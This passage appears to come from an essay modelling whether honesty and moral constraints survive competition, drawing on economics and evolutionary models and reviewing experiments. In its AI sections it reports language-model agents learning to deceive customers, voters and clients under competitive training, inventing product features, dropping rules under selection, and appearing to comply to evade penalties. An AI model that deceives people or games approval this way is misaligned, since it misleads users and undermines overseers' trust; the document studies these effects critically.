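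Traders' preferences over consumption, including their attitudes to risk, have no effect on who survives. This gives Christiano's claim about patience a precise form. All the traders in the model are free to buy the same assets, but the arithmetic can be extended to an investor with a scruple. Suppose she knows that the odds are even but dislikes the business that prospers in state A, so she puts only 40 per cent of her investments there. Her wealth then changes exactly as if she believed that A had a 40 per cent chance, and she falls behind by 2 per cent per period. At 45 per cent she falls behind by only 0.5 per cent, since halving a small departure from the best portfolio cuts its cost to about a quarter. If she refuses the asset altogether, she loses everything the first time A occurs. Real industries rarely pay in only one state, so avoiding one of them would normally cost much less.

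The result also requires total resources to be bounded or grow slowly, and markets to be complete. When people cannot trade on every event, as in actual economies, Blume and Easley find that the result may fail and that traders' other preferences can affect who survives.

### When everyone runs the same risk

The growth rates so far have been steady. When they vary, the average growth rate can mislead, as Brennan and Lo's (2011) model of natural selection in *The Origin of Behavior* shows. A population that has two or four offspring per head, with equal probability each generation, averages three. But in the long run it grows more slowly than one that always has three, because 2 × 4 is less than 3 × 3. Long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithm of growth, so c must be measured by its effect on that average.

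In Brennan and Lo's main example, each individual chooses between actions *a* and *b*. In 60 per cent of generations *a* yields three offspring and *b* none, and in the other 40 per cent the yields are reversed. An individual who always chooses *a* has 1.8 offspring on average, which is the most possible. But a type whose members all choose *a* dies out in the first generation when *a* yields none. The type that grows fastest chooses *a* 60 per cent of the time, although its members average only 1.56 offspring. A type that chooses *a* 70 per cent of the time falls behind at about 2.3 per cent per generation, so its numbers relative to the fastest type halve about every 31 generations. Brennan and Lo prove in general that every slower type shrinks exponentially relative to the fastest, which is the growth-gap formula again.

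These results depend on everyone facing the same conditions at the same time. If each individual's luck is independent, a type with many members that always chooses *a* does not die out, and selection favours it.

The same distinction can change the sign of a continuing cost. Suppose an honest trader's capital grows by a steady 3 per cent a year, while a ruthless trader's grows by 6 per cent in 19 years out of 20 and halves in the other year because of a scandal. The ruthless trader's average annual growth is 3.2 per cent, but over the long run his capital compounds at only about 2.1 per cent. If a regulator's crackdown hits all ruthless traders in the same year, the honest ones outgrow them. If scandals strike separately, and successful traders keep setting up new ones who run their own risks, a large population of ruthless traders grows at nearly the full 3.2 per cent and outgrows the honest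 ones. The continuing cost of honesty is therefore negative in the first case and positive in the second, although each trader faces the same odds in both.

### AI agents that choose between a task and a rule

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this model to copies of an AI agent that must sometimes choose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. For example, someone may ask an assistant to send a document it should withhold. In each generation, people reward either the task action or the conduct action, and the reward is the same for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action multiply, and the others disappear.

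If people reward the task in 80 per cent of generations and the rule in the rest, a lineage (all the copies descended from one agent) that always chooses the task lasts five generations on average. The lineage that grows fastest has 80 per cent of its copies choose the task and 20 per cent choose the rule, even though its copies are then rewarded only 68 per cent of the time on average. Any other mix lowers the growth rate by the relative entropy between the mix and the reward frequencies, the same quantity that measured belief errors among investors. A lineage whose growth rate is lower by 0.01 per generation is 37 per cent as large as the fastest after 100 generations.

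How much a rule slows a lineage's growth therefore depends on the environment. In a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, a lineage that loses a tenth of its copies each generation by following the rule halves relative to one that ignores it about every seven generations. Where people never reward breaking the rule, the lineage that never breaks it grows fastest. If the designers have misjudged the rule and people reward breaking it 5 per cent of the time, a lineage with an absolute ban dies out after 20 encounters on average.

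The penalty is that severe because the model assumes that copies taking the unrewarded action leave no successors. An appendix relaxes this assumption, so that a copy that refuses a rewarded task loses only half its successors, while one that breaks a rule when people reward conduct still loses all of them. Always following the rule then gives the fastest growth as long as people reward the task no more than half the time. An absolute constraint can therefore win, provided that breaking it loses a copy more successors than refusing a task does.

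An agent might instead use fixed weights to compare the task with the rule. Like the trader whose constraint has a finite weight, it will break the rule once the task is valuable enough. One simulation included 144 kinds of situation, some of which called for a strict rule and others for a compromise. Even an agent with the best fixed weights gave up 0.074 per generation, enough to halve a lineage's relative size about every nine generations. An agent that learned from experience how often people reward the task in each situation gave up only 0.005 after 20,000 generations.

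But an agent that learns its values can also unlearn them. After 100 encounters in which people rewarded the rule, it takes about 100 sandbox encounters before at least half of the copies break it, but if someone checks one copy per encounter, a first breach is likely within 12. Small neural networks trained on their whole history resisted unlearning in much the same way, but networks trained only on the latest observation broke the rule more than 97 per cent of the time after fewer than four sandbox encounters per situation. In these cases the value disappears because the agent changes, even if no rival displaces it. Brennan and colleagues have not tested a full-sized language model, and their agents cannot manipulate the people who judge them or ask for clarification.

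### Limits, luck and separate niches

Growth stops when land, customers or raw materials run out. Whether the holders' decline also stops depends on the kind of cost they bear. The family firm that gives away a tenth of its profits falls behind only while firms can reinvest profits in growth, so once growth stops, the ratio stays at the level it has reached. A potter who throws her pots by hand still spends more hours on each one than her rivals do when the market is stagnant. If her higher costs mean that she replaces departing customers more slowly than they do, she keeps falling behind and exp(−ct) still applies.

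In small populations, chance can outweigh the growth gap. The Moran process, a standard model in population genetics, illustrates this. Suppose there is a fixed number of firms, half of them honest. From time to time, a randomly chosen firm closes and a copy of another replaces it, with each honest firm 0.5 per cent less likely to be copied than each of the others. With 20 firms, the honest type has a 48.8 per cent probability of eventually taking over the whole population, compared with 50 per cent if honesty had no cost. With 2,000 firms, the probability is below 1 per cent. Roughly, chance dominates when c (per generation) multiplied by the number of competitors is well below one. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026), which follows simulated populations of AI models, drift was likewise the main source of change when no mutations occurred,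 and starting conditions largely decided the outcome. Chance does not protect a value, since it can also eliminate the honest firms, but it makes the outcome depend much less on a small cost.

Holders can also survive if they and their rivals compete for partly different resources, as Millidge's plankton do. Suppose some customers seek out honest sellers, and the fewer such sellers there are, the more of this custom each one gets. If it adds a × (1 − s) to the holders' growth when their share is s, it offsets their cost exactly when

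s = 1 − c ÷ a

If *a* is 2 per cent and the cost is 0.5 per cent, holders end up with 75 per cent of the market whatever share they start with. At a cost of 1.5 per cent they end up with 25 per cent, and at 2 per cent they disappear. Such a niche preserves a value for as long as the demand lasts, but it caps the share its holders can reach. The model in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) is similar in that the survival of less rational traders depends on how the two types of trader affect each other as well as on the frictions each type faces.

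### When sanctions make rule-breaking unprofitable

Holders may be able to punish rivals who cheat. Suppose traders meet in random pairs. A rival gains c from cheating, but if his partner is a holder, she reports him and he loses F. Reporting costs her k. Measured as changes in annual growth, the payoffs are:

| | Partner is a holder | Partner is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Holder receives** | 0 | −k |
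| **Rival receives** | c − F | c |

When holders make up a share s of the traders, a holder receives −k(1 − s) on average and a rival receives c − Fs. Holders grow faster when the first amount exceeds the second, which happens when

s > (c + k) ÷ (F + k)

If cheating gains 0.5 per cent, reporting costs 1 per cent and the sanction is 2 per cent, the threshold is half the market. Holders with 60 per cent of the market gain on their rivals by 0.3 per cent a year and eventually take it over. Holders with 40 per cent lose 0.3 per cent a year to them, and the rate rises as their share shrinks. At 10 per cent they lose 1.2 per cent a year, more than twice the 0.5 per cent they would lose by being honest without reporting, because they keep paying to report cheats they can no longer deter.

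Public enforcement lowers the threshold to 25 per cent if everyone pays for the courts through taxes, because reporting then costs holders nothing extra. If the sanction is smaller than the gain from cheating, the threshold exceeds 100 per cent, so no majority is large enough.

The table treats every holder as willing to report cheats. An honest trader who leaves the reporting to others saves k each time he meets a cheat, so as long as any cheats remain, he outgrows the traders who report them. As such traders spread, sanctions become rarer and cheating may become profitable again, even if most traders are still honest.

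Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find the same weakness in a model of AI systems that depend on human support. Some systems use resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. If all systems share the benefits of a thriving human population, selection removes the helpful ones, because they copy themselves less and gain nothing extra in return. They can survive if people single them out for support, for instance by restoring them first after a failure that hits many copies at once. But telling helpful systems from unhelpful ones takes effort, and when everyone shares the resulting benefits equally, selection favours people who leave that work to others. Even if those who do the work get some private reward, the practice survives only if enough people already take part.

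Heavier sanctions lower the threshold in the formula because it assumes that holders always recognise a cheat. Lo and Zhao drop that assumption. When evaluation is imperfect, penalties must be strong enough to deter harmful behaviour but not so strong that evading them, or merely appearing to comply, brings a higher payoff than complying. Even after a successful period of control, the costly behaviour gradually erodes once the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding it. The payoff table shows the same result for a market that abolishes its sanctions, since honest traders lose ground whatever their share when F is zero.

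## Commitment models: when a binding disposition repays its cost

Sanctions protect honest traders by punishing cheats afterwards. Customers can also protect honest traders beforehand, by refusing to deal with anyone they expect to cheat. An honest trader may then get offers that a known cheat never receives, so the continuing cost of his honesty can fall below zero.

### How fewer options can pay

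Most work on this subject goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling and *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She would gladly promise to keep quiet, but once free she would have no reason to keep the promise, and both of them know it. As Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* retells it, Schelling suggested that she confess a terrible crime to the kidnapper, so that he could testify against her if she talked. The confession takes away an option she would later want, and it may save her life, though few victims have a crime that serious to confess.

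The confession is a commitment device, which makes a promise or threat credible by removing or penalising the option to go back on it. Bonds, collateral and escrow do the same in business, and the economist Robert Frank thinks that emotions do it in ordinary life. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) starts from the blush, which may embarrass a liar but is a great advantage to someone who needs other people's trust. Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his argument that guilt holds people back when cool calculation favours cheating, and anger drives them to punish a cheat when calculation favours letting the matter go. One of Frank's examples is two friends who want to open a restaurant. The cook could exaggerate food costs and the bookkeeper could falsify the accounts,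 so each needs to believe that the other would feel too guilty to cheat.

A small trust game shows what such a disposition is worth. A customer has 3 units of money and can pay them in advance to a trader, who can turn them into goods worth 6. An honest trader hands over goods worth 4 and keeps the rest, while a cheat keeps everything. The customer and trader meet only once, and the customer has no legal recourse if cheated.

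| | Customer gets | Trader gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer refuses to pay** | 3 | 0 |
| **Customer pays an honest trader** | 4 | 2 |
| **Customer pays a cheat** | 0 | 6 |

Once a trader has a customer's money, he earns 4 more by cheating than by being honest. A customer who knows he will cheat refuses to pay him, and he earns nothing. If she knows he could not bring himself to cheat, she pays him and he earns 2.

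Commitment can reward unpleasant dispositions in the same way. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide 4 euros and the other can only accept or refuse. If she refuses, both get nothing. If she will accept any positive amount, she can expect 1 euro at most. If the proposer knows she is spiteful enough to reject anything below 2 euros, she gets 2. Her spite gives her a larger share without creating any wealth.

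### How many traders will be honest

Honest traders and cheats live side by side in most societies. Frank, in *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, attributes this to the time and money it takes to tell them apart. If every cheat were born with a letter D on his forehead, cheats could deal only with each other and would die out.

The trust game gives the share of honest traders at which both types do equally well. (The numbers here are illustrative and are not Frank's.) Let h be the share of traders who are honest, and suppose a customer can pay k to find out for certain which type she faces. If she pays every trader without checking, she gets 4h on average. If she checks, she deals with the honest ones and keeps her 3 when she finds a cheat, so she averages 4h + 3(1 − h) − k. Checking beats blind trust when

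h < 1 − k ÷ 3

If a check costs 0.3, customers check when fewer than 90 per cent of traders are honest. Honest traders then earn 2 and cheats earn nothing, so honesty spreads. Above 90 per cent, customers stop checking, each cheat earns 6, and cheating spreads. The population settles at 90 per cent honest, where customers check two-thirds of the time and cheats also earn 2 on average. If a check costs 0.6, only 80 per cent are honest. This agrees with Frank's conclusion that the share of defectors rises with the cost of detecting character.

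In the model, honesty also has no advantage that would help it spread when fewer than 30 per cent of traders are honest. A check that costs 0.3 is then not worth buying, because it would probably only confirm that the customer should keep her money. She refuses everyone, so honest and dishonest traders both earn nothing.

Now suppose that customers can read a trader's manner for free but sometimes misread it. An honest trader seems honest with probability p and a cheat seems honest with probability q. While customers deal only with those who seem honest, an honest trader earns 2p on average and a cheat earns 6q, so honesty pays better when

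p ÷ q > 3

The 3 on the right is what a cheat takes from a deal divided by what an honest trader keeps. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, honest traders earn 1.8 and cheats earn 1.2, so honest traders spread until they make up 96 per cent of the market. By then three-quarters of the traders who seem shifty are honest, which is just enough to make them worth trusting, so customers start to ignore their suspicions. If cheats are better actors and q is 0.4, they earn 2.4 and outgrow the honest traders. Once the honest share has fallen to about 57 per cent, customers refuse everyone and trade stops.

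Customers therefore need to judge traders more accurately when the temptation to cheat is greater. If a cheat can make fifty times an honest profit, then for honesty to be more profitable, customers must mistake cheats for honest traders less than a fiftieth as often as they correctly recognise honest ones. A customer may be that accurate about a grocer she sees every week, but probably not about a man selling shares by telephone.

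### Looking honest without being honest

The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximiser" always does whatever serves her best, given what other people do. A "constrained maximiser" keeps a mutually beneficial bargain with people she expects to keep it too, even when she could gain by breaking it. Gauthier supposes that people are translucent, meaning others can read their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing. If they are translucent enough, constrained maximisers get into enough good bargains to do better than straightforward maximisers, so a self-interested person would choose to become one.

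A constrained maximiser is willing to defect against a straightforward maximiser, while the honest trader won't lie even to a liar. Her constraint puts her at less of a disadvantage than his does, because cheats she recognises can't exploit it.

Critics have long objected that the best disposition is to look constrained and cheat whenever it is safe. In the trust game, a cheat who passes for honest earns three times as much as an honest player. Gauthier can reply that translucent people do not control what others see in them, so anyone who plans to cheat when it is safe risks giving herself away. This is a good reply to an individual choosing what kind of person to be, but it is weaker over many generations, or many hires at a firm, because the cheats who seem most honest earn the most and q rises.

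Customers may become better at spotting cheats at the same time. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes an arms race between reading intentions and faking them, which may or may not end in a standoff. Frank argued that evolution will favor more scrutiny when cheats do more damage. By parallel reasoning, it will favor more manipulation when successful cheating brings larger gains. A cheat in the trust game gains 6 by fooling a customer, who saves only 3 by seeing through him, so the cheat has more reason to improve. The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson expect no standoff. They suggest that a successful signal of trustworthiness attracts mimics until it conveys nothing, and that people then find a new signal, which is mimicked in turn.

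A costly signal is harder to fake because sending it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the commitment. For example, a trader might refund customers for a fault that none of them had noticed. Demanding religious practices may work in the same way. But the trader has to keep paying for the signal, so he comes out ahead only if it brings him enough extra business.

Philosophers also dispute whether it is rational to act on a constraint when the chance to cheat arrives, even if it was rational to acquire it. Selection does not depend on the answer, because the disposition spreads if people who have it prosper. The dispute matters more for an agent that can revise its dispositions at will, because customers have little reason to trust a constraint that a trader can drop once he has their money.

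### When nobody can see what others value

Economists have asked more generally which preferences selection favours. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced the usual method, now called the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. People act on their preferences, but their material payoffs determine which preferences spread. Someone may enjoy keeping her word, but only the money she earns affects how much her type spreads.

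The method is easiest to follow in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Selfish people always defect, while conditional cooperators prefer to cooperate with anyone who will do the same.

If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, conditional cooperators earn 3 with each other and 1 with selfish people. Selfish people earn 1 with everybody, so conditional cooperators spread even from a tiny minority. If preferences are hidden and conditional cooperators cooperate anyway, they earn 3x on average, where x is their share of the population. Selfish people earn 5x + (1 − x), which is always more.

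General proofs support the same conclusion. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that when people are matched at random and cannot see each other's preferences, selection weakly favours those who maximise their material payoffs. An honest disposition can survive under these conditions if it leads to the same behaviour as a selfish one, but it then brings little benefit to anyone.

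Dekel and his colleagues also found that universal defection is no longer stable if people occasionally learn for certain what the other person values. Newcomers who cooperate only when they have proof that they have met one of their own kind earn 3 in those rare meetings and 1 in all others, so they never do worse than the incumbents and sometimes do better. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that universal defection stays stable if people receive an almost uninformative signal of each other's values, no matter how often they receive it. So does any other outcome in which each person would lose by changing course alone. When cooperators are rare, almost everyone whom a poor signal identifies as a cooperator is selfish.

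Samuelson concluded from such results that theorists cannot simply assume that people see each other's preferences. A model should explain why preferences are visible, given that selfish people would like to hide theirs.

Cooperative people can also prosper without recognising each other if they meet more often than they would by chance. Alger and Weibull (2013) study this case, which economists call assortative matching, in *Homo Moralis*. A *Homo moralis* gives some weight to her own payoff and some to what she would get if the other person acted as she does. Selection favours a weight on the second that equals the degree of assortment.

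A simple version of the prisoner's dilemma shows how much assortment it takes. Suppose a fraction r of everyone's meetings are with their own type and the rest are random, and that cooperators cooperate with everybody. Cooperators then do better when

3r − 1 > (1 − r)x

Cooperators die out if assortment, r, is below one-third and take over if it is above one-half. At 0.4 they settle at a third of the population. Families, small towns and professional guilds may reach such levels of assortment. An anonymous market probably does not, unless its rules lead honest and dishonest people to sort themselves into different parts of it. Assortment helps much less if people compete mainly with those they cooperate with, because one cooperator's gain then comes at another's expense.

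### Whether people can tell

These models leave open the empirical question of whether people can recognise those who will cooperate. People do seem to have some of the dispositions that Frank describes. In laboratory trust games, many send money back to strangers although they could keep it all. In ultimatum games, many reject unfair offers at their own expense, while chimpanzees in a similar game do not. But a population could be full of honest people who cannot identify each other, and their honesty would then bring them no net benefit.

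Experiments with conversation bear more closely on recognition. Cooperation rises sharply when players can talk to one another before deciding in private. David Sally estimated in 1995 that unenforced promises to cooperate raise cooperation by 12 to 30 per cent, depending on the statistical model. This may be partly because players learn whom to trust, but they may also feel bound by what they have said or like each other more after talking. In that case, conversation could make everyone more cooperative without giving honest people an advantage over cheats.

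Even good detection in a laboratory would be weak evidence of good detection in markets. Players in experiments stand to gain a few dollars and have no practice at deceiving people for a living. A fraudster who has stayed in business for ten years has deceived many customers, so q is likely to be higher for him than for a volunteer in an experiment.

### An AI that cannot defect

People can fake their dispositions, but a machine that others can inspect might remove this difficulty. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems without strong moral constraints have a competitive advantage, since they can behave well when it is useful and keep their other options. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, agree that constraints may disappear, but in their model this happens because constraints are valuable, and that value eventually destroys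 the demand for them.

Ao and Wu use a prisoner's dilemma in which the players' preferences are hidden. Each player picks an AI to act for her, either a "moral AI" that can only cooperate or an unconstrained AI that can cooperate or defect. Each side sees the other's choice of AI before they act. A selfish player who chooses the moral AI to look trustworthy also gives up the option to defect, so she cannot fake the signal. This closes the loophole in Gauthier's argument, at least while the AI's constraints hold and outsiders can verify them. Existing standards do not provide this verification. The Agent2Agent protocol, for example, makes an AI agent disclose its provider and capabilities but does not certify how it will behave.

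The paper's illustration uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and assumes that conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 3 more than the money it brings. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. If they make up 40 per cent, everyone defects and earns 1, and because earnings are equal, their share does not change.

When the moral AI is available, 70 per cent of conditional cooperators adopt it. The rest keep an unconstrained AI and cooperate whenever they meet a user of the moral AI. Selfish people all keep the unconstrained AI and defect. Conditional cooperators earn an average payoff of about 1.31, and selfish people about 2.12. Both types earn more than they did without AI, but selfish people gain far more because they can exploit everyone whose AI cannot defect.

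The conditional cooperators' share therefore falls. As it does, a user of the moral AI meets fewer people who will respond to her commitment, so fewer conditional cooperators want the AI. Demand reaches zero when conditional cooperators make up a sixth of the population, down from 40 per cent. Everybody then defects again, as before the AI arrived, but fewer people remain who would cooperate in better conditions.

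Two changes to the model have opposite effects on the long-run share of cooperators. If each person sees the other's AI only half the time, the moral AI loses its appeal sooner and the share stops falling at a third. If the AI's constraint fails one time in ten, leaving its user free to defect, adopting it becomes slightly more attractive and the share falls further, to 15.5 per cent.

Giving people the right to refuse makes more difference. Ao and Wu let each person see the other's AI and walk away for a modest payoff. In one possible outcome, everyone, including the selfish, adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not. Everyone then earns 3, and selection against conditional cooperators stops. This is not guaranteed, because selfish people do better in other possible outcomes. Conditional cooperators do not earn more than selfish people in any outcome.

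The model's moral AI is also unusually defenceless, since it cooperates even with partners it can see are free to defect. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that if players submit computer programs that can read each other, the programs can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once by cooperating only when the other program will. These programs implement Gauthier's constrained maximiser. A firm choosing a negotiating AI would have good reason to prefer this design to one that anyone can exploit. Ao and Wu's result is a theorem about a simple game, not an empirical finding, and it applies best where people must deal with whomever they meet and cannot respond in kind.

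### Whom the constraint protects

Every version of this mechanism requires someone to learn about the constraint and respond in a way that benefits the person who holds it. The customer in the trust game does this by paying in advance. Armies may do it by sparing prisoners when the enemy does the same. The tourist who will never come back can do it only if he can judge the trader before he buys. The widow who will never read her contract, farm animals, and people not yet born cannot do it at all.

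A constraint that protects outsiders may even drive partners away. An accountant who will not help clients evade tax is honest with the state, but the state does not choose who prepares a client's accounts. Clients who want to pay less tax can see her scruples and hire someone else because of them. Proposers in an ultimatum game would likewise avoid the spiteful responder if they could choose whom to play with. Visibility and free choice of partner make honesty towards customers profitable, but in these cases they raise the continuing cost of honesty towards everyone else. An employer who refuses to underpay her workers can lose business in the same way if her customers care only about the price.

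Frank's account of the emotions suggests that people who cannot judge a man's honesty may still benefit from it. Guilt is hard to control selectively, so a man who blushes when he lies to a customer who can judge him may also blush when he lies to one who cannot. If he cannot have one reaction without the other, what he gains from the trust of people who can judge him also makes up for what he loses by being honest with people who cannot. How far this holds depends on how selectively people can apply their scruples. Many men in history have been scrupulous with their equals and merciless to their servants. A firm can be selective more easily still, by writing one policy for customers who have lawyers and another for those who do not.

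## Experiments on honesty and other moral constraints under competition

Honesty can earn a trader money when customers can see it and lose him money when they cannot. Experiments could measure the size of these effects, but most have instead tested whether people or AI agents behave worse once they have to compete. Those results show how strong the temptation is, but not how much those who resist it continue to lose.

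### People competing for small sums

In a well-known experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) had people choose between money and the life of a mouse. More of them gave up money to save the mouse when they decided alone than when they competed in a market. Later experimenters used other designs, got mixed results and questioned what the original finding meant. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) point out in *Competition and moral behavior* that Falk and Szech used one very specific procedure to answer a very broad question, whether market interaction erodes moral values.

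Huber and colleagues therefore invited research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. Each experiment needed a competitive version and a control version, with real money at stake. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, the organisers drew 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. In January 2022, 18,123 people took part, about 400 in each experiment.

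The research teams interpreted both competition and morality differently. In one experiment, people solved puzzles for five minutes and received 10 pence for each correct answer they claimed. In the competitive version, anyone who claimed more than a randomly chosen opponent got another 70 pence. In a second experiment, the best of 25 players at a tedious task won £10, and everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity. In a third, players received symbolic medals for their rank and could then pay a little to raise or lower other players' earnings.

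On average, competition made people behave slightly worse. The effect was −0.086 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups divided by the spread among individuals. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If people from the competitive and control versions were paired at random, the competitor would behave worse in about 52 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 if competition had no effect.

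The results also varied widely between designs. By a strict statistical test, competition made behaviour worse in four experiments and better in one. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies from design to design with a standard deviation of 0.17, twice the average effect. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could expect a result anywhere between −0.48 and +0.31. Falk and Szech's experiment may be sound, but on this evidence researchers can learn little about markets in general from a single design.

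The average may be a slight overestimate. Dropout rates differed between the two versions in four experiments, and the estimate without those four is −0.066. The half of the designs that other teams rated more highly showed no clear effect.

The comparison most relevant to the honest trader is between experiments in which bad behaviour helped people to win and experiments in which it did not. Misconduct improved the chance of winning in 26 of the 45 designs, including the puzzles. Someone who solved eight puzzles and claimed ten gained 20 pence in the control version but could gain 90 pence in the competitive one, so competition made honesty up to four and a half times as expensive. Yet Huber and colleagues found no reliable difference between the 26 designs and the others, although they had too few designs to detect a modest one.

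So most people do not seem to give up their scruples as soon as honesty costs them more, at least when they play strangers for pence in a single sitting. This is reassuring about people's characters, but an honest player in the puzzle experiment who keeps losing the 70 pence to liars still ends up poorer. The study measured how people behaved, but not how much the honest players lost.

Losing may itself make people less honest. One team analyzed the winners and losers of a number-guessing game separately and reported in The Conversation (2023) that only the losers became more dishonest, with an effect of −0.34. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody had yet replicated it. If the result holds up, a value that keeps putting people at a disadvantage could weaken over time, because an honest trader would be most tempted to lie after his honesty had put him behind.

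### AI models trained to please an audience

Researchers can train an AI model under competitive pressure, then have it compete against its earlier self to measure both its competitive gain and its misconduct. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama, in simulated sales, elections and social media. "Moloch" is some writers' name for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

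Each model wrote two messages about the same product, political candidate or news story. Twenty simulated customers, voters or readers, all played by another language model, each picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models were instructed to stay truthful throughout, and a larger model checked their messages for false or harmful content.

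The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean training gave no advantage over the untrained model.

| Task and misconduct | Model | Win rate after training | Messages with misconduct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales: misrepresenting the product** | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| **Elections: disinformation** | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
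| | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| **Social media: disinformation** | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models. Overall, misconduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. The exception was Llama on social media, which spread less disinformation after training and still won more readers.

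El and Zou's summary reports these results as percentage increases and sometimes pairs figures from different training runs. For example, it lists a 6.3 per cent gain in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but the gain comes from the simpler training method and the rise from text feedback. The 14 per cent rise is from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches in every thousand.

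These low rates limit how much of the gain could have come from lying. After text feedback, Llama misrepresented the product in 2.6 per cent of its pitches. If all of those pitches had won and its honest pitches had won only half the time, its win rate would have been 51.3 per cent, but it was 55.9. Unless the checker missed many lies, more than three-quarters of the advantage came from something else, perhaps better writing, which an honest seller could copy. By the same reasoning, disinformation accounts for at most 2.4 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. In the elections this reasoning gives no useful limit, because disinformation was common enough to account for Qwen's whole gain.

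The lasting disadvantage of honesty in the sales task was therefore probably much smaller than the headline gain. Measuring it directly would require training another copy on the same feedback with every misleading pitch removed, and seeing how far it fell behind. With the simpler method, training also increased Qwen's misrepresentations by 57 per cent but raised its win rate by less than a tenth of a point. Competition can apparently reduce honesty even when lying does not help anyone win.

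El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This suggests that the gain was not limited to simulated customers. But the people judged only what they read. In one example, the trained model called a watch case silicone although the product description did not mention the material. The comparisons did not test whether buyers would come back after finding out what the case was made of.

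A win rate also does not translate directly into a growth gap. A seller who wins 55.9 per cent of customers against an otherwise equal rival sells about 27 per cent more than the rival, but that lead widens only if he can reinvest the extra profit. El and Zou's models competed for one customer's choice at a time and had nothing to reinvest.

### Contracts won with false claims

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that deception emerges among competing AI agents as an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. In their experiment, two agents bid for a client's contract, each with a private file on its own abilities, costs and limitations. A language model played the client and saw only what the agents said, while another model with access to the files counted the false claims. The experiment used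 50 contracts and six models.

After a bidding session, an agent could review what had happened and rewrite its own instructions. Win rates then rose steeply. Among agents with no instructions about deception, GPT-5's share of contracts won rose from 6 to 48 per cent, and Qwen's from 8 to 44. The share of GPT-5's turns that contained a false claim rose from 64 to 78 per cent, and Qwen's from 52 to 68.

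The agents may not have won the contracts by lying. Before the revision, both had lied in nearly 90% or more of their sessions while losing almost every contract. Permission to deceive had made GPT-5 lie more often without winning much more. The revision may also have taught the agents to answer the client's needs or to attack a rival's weak points, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these tactics from the effect of deception.

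Ying and colleagues also told some agents, including Gemini and Kimi, to revise their instructions towards honesty. Gemini won every contract, but both agents still made false claims in about 40 per cent of their turns. They also made more false claims per session than agents who revised without guidance (above 5, compared with about 3.7). Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign of the greater rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although by their own definition it counts deceptive claims. The contest therefore provides little evidence about how a truthful bidder would do.

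Agents that revised their instructions towards deception transferred what they had learned better than those that revised them towards honesty. In nine new kinds of contract, Qwen won every time after the deceptive revision and 67 per cent of the time after the honest one. This is plausible, since an exaggeration suits any client, whereas a truthful bid depends on what the bidder can do. But each agent revised its instructions only once, and the experiment did not test evolutionary stability because it had no population in which one type could replace another. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture the effects of long-term reputation.

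### When lies cost sales

Reputation is the main reason to expect that lying will help less in a real market than in a single contest. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a simulated online marketplace would restrain AI sellers from lying. Each seller knew some of its product's true features and wrote its own listing. Under competitive pressure, the sellers invented features in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the model, despite instructions to be honest.

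A marketplace usually cannot check whether a jacket is waterproof, so it relies on complaints, and some buyers complain by mistake. Cutting a seller's rating in proportion to complaints therefore punishes honest sellers too. Suppose 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, the rating falls by the complaint rate each round, and a seller recovers a fifth of the lost ground each round. A seller who never lies then ends up with 3.75 stars out of 5. If customers avoid sellers with less than five stars, a badly designed reputation system adds to the continuing cost of honesty.

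A flat penalty has another fault, because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely. The same lie draws fewer complaints when a seller with five stars tells it, so the best-rated sellers can lie most cheaply. Yang and colleagues correct both faults with this formula:

rating penalty = strength × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − tolerance)

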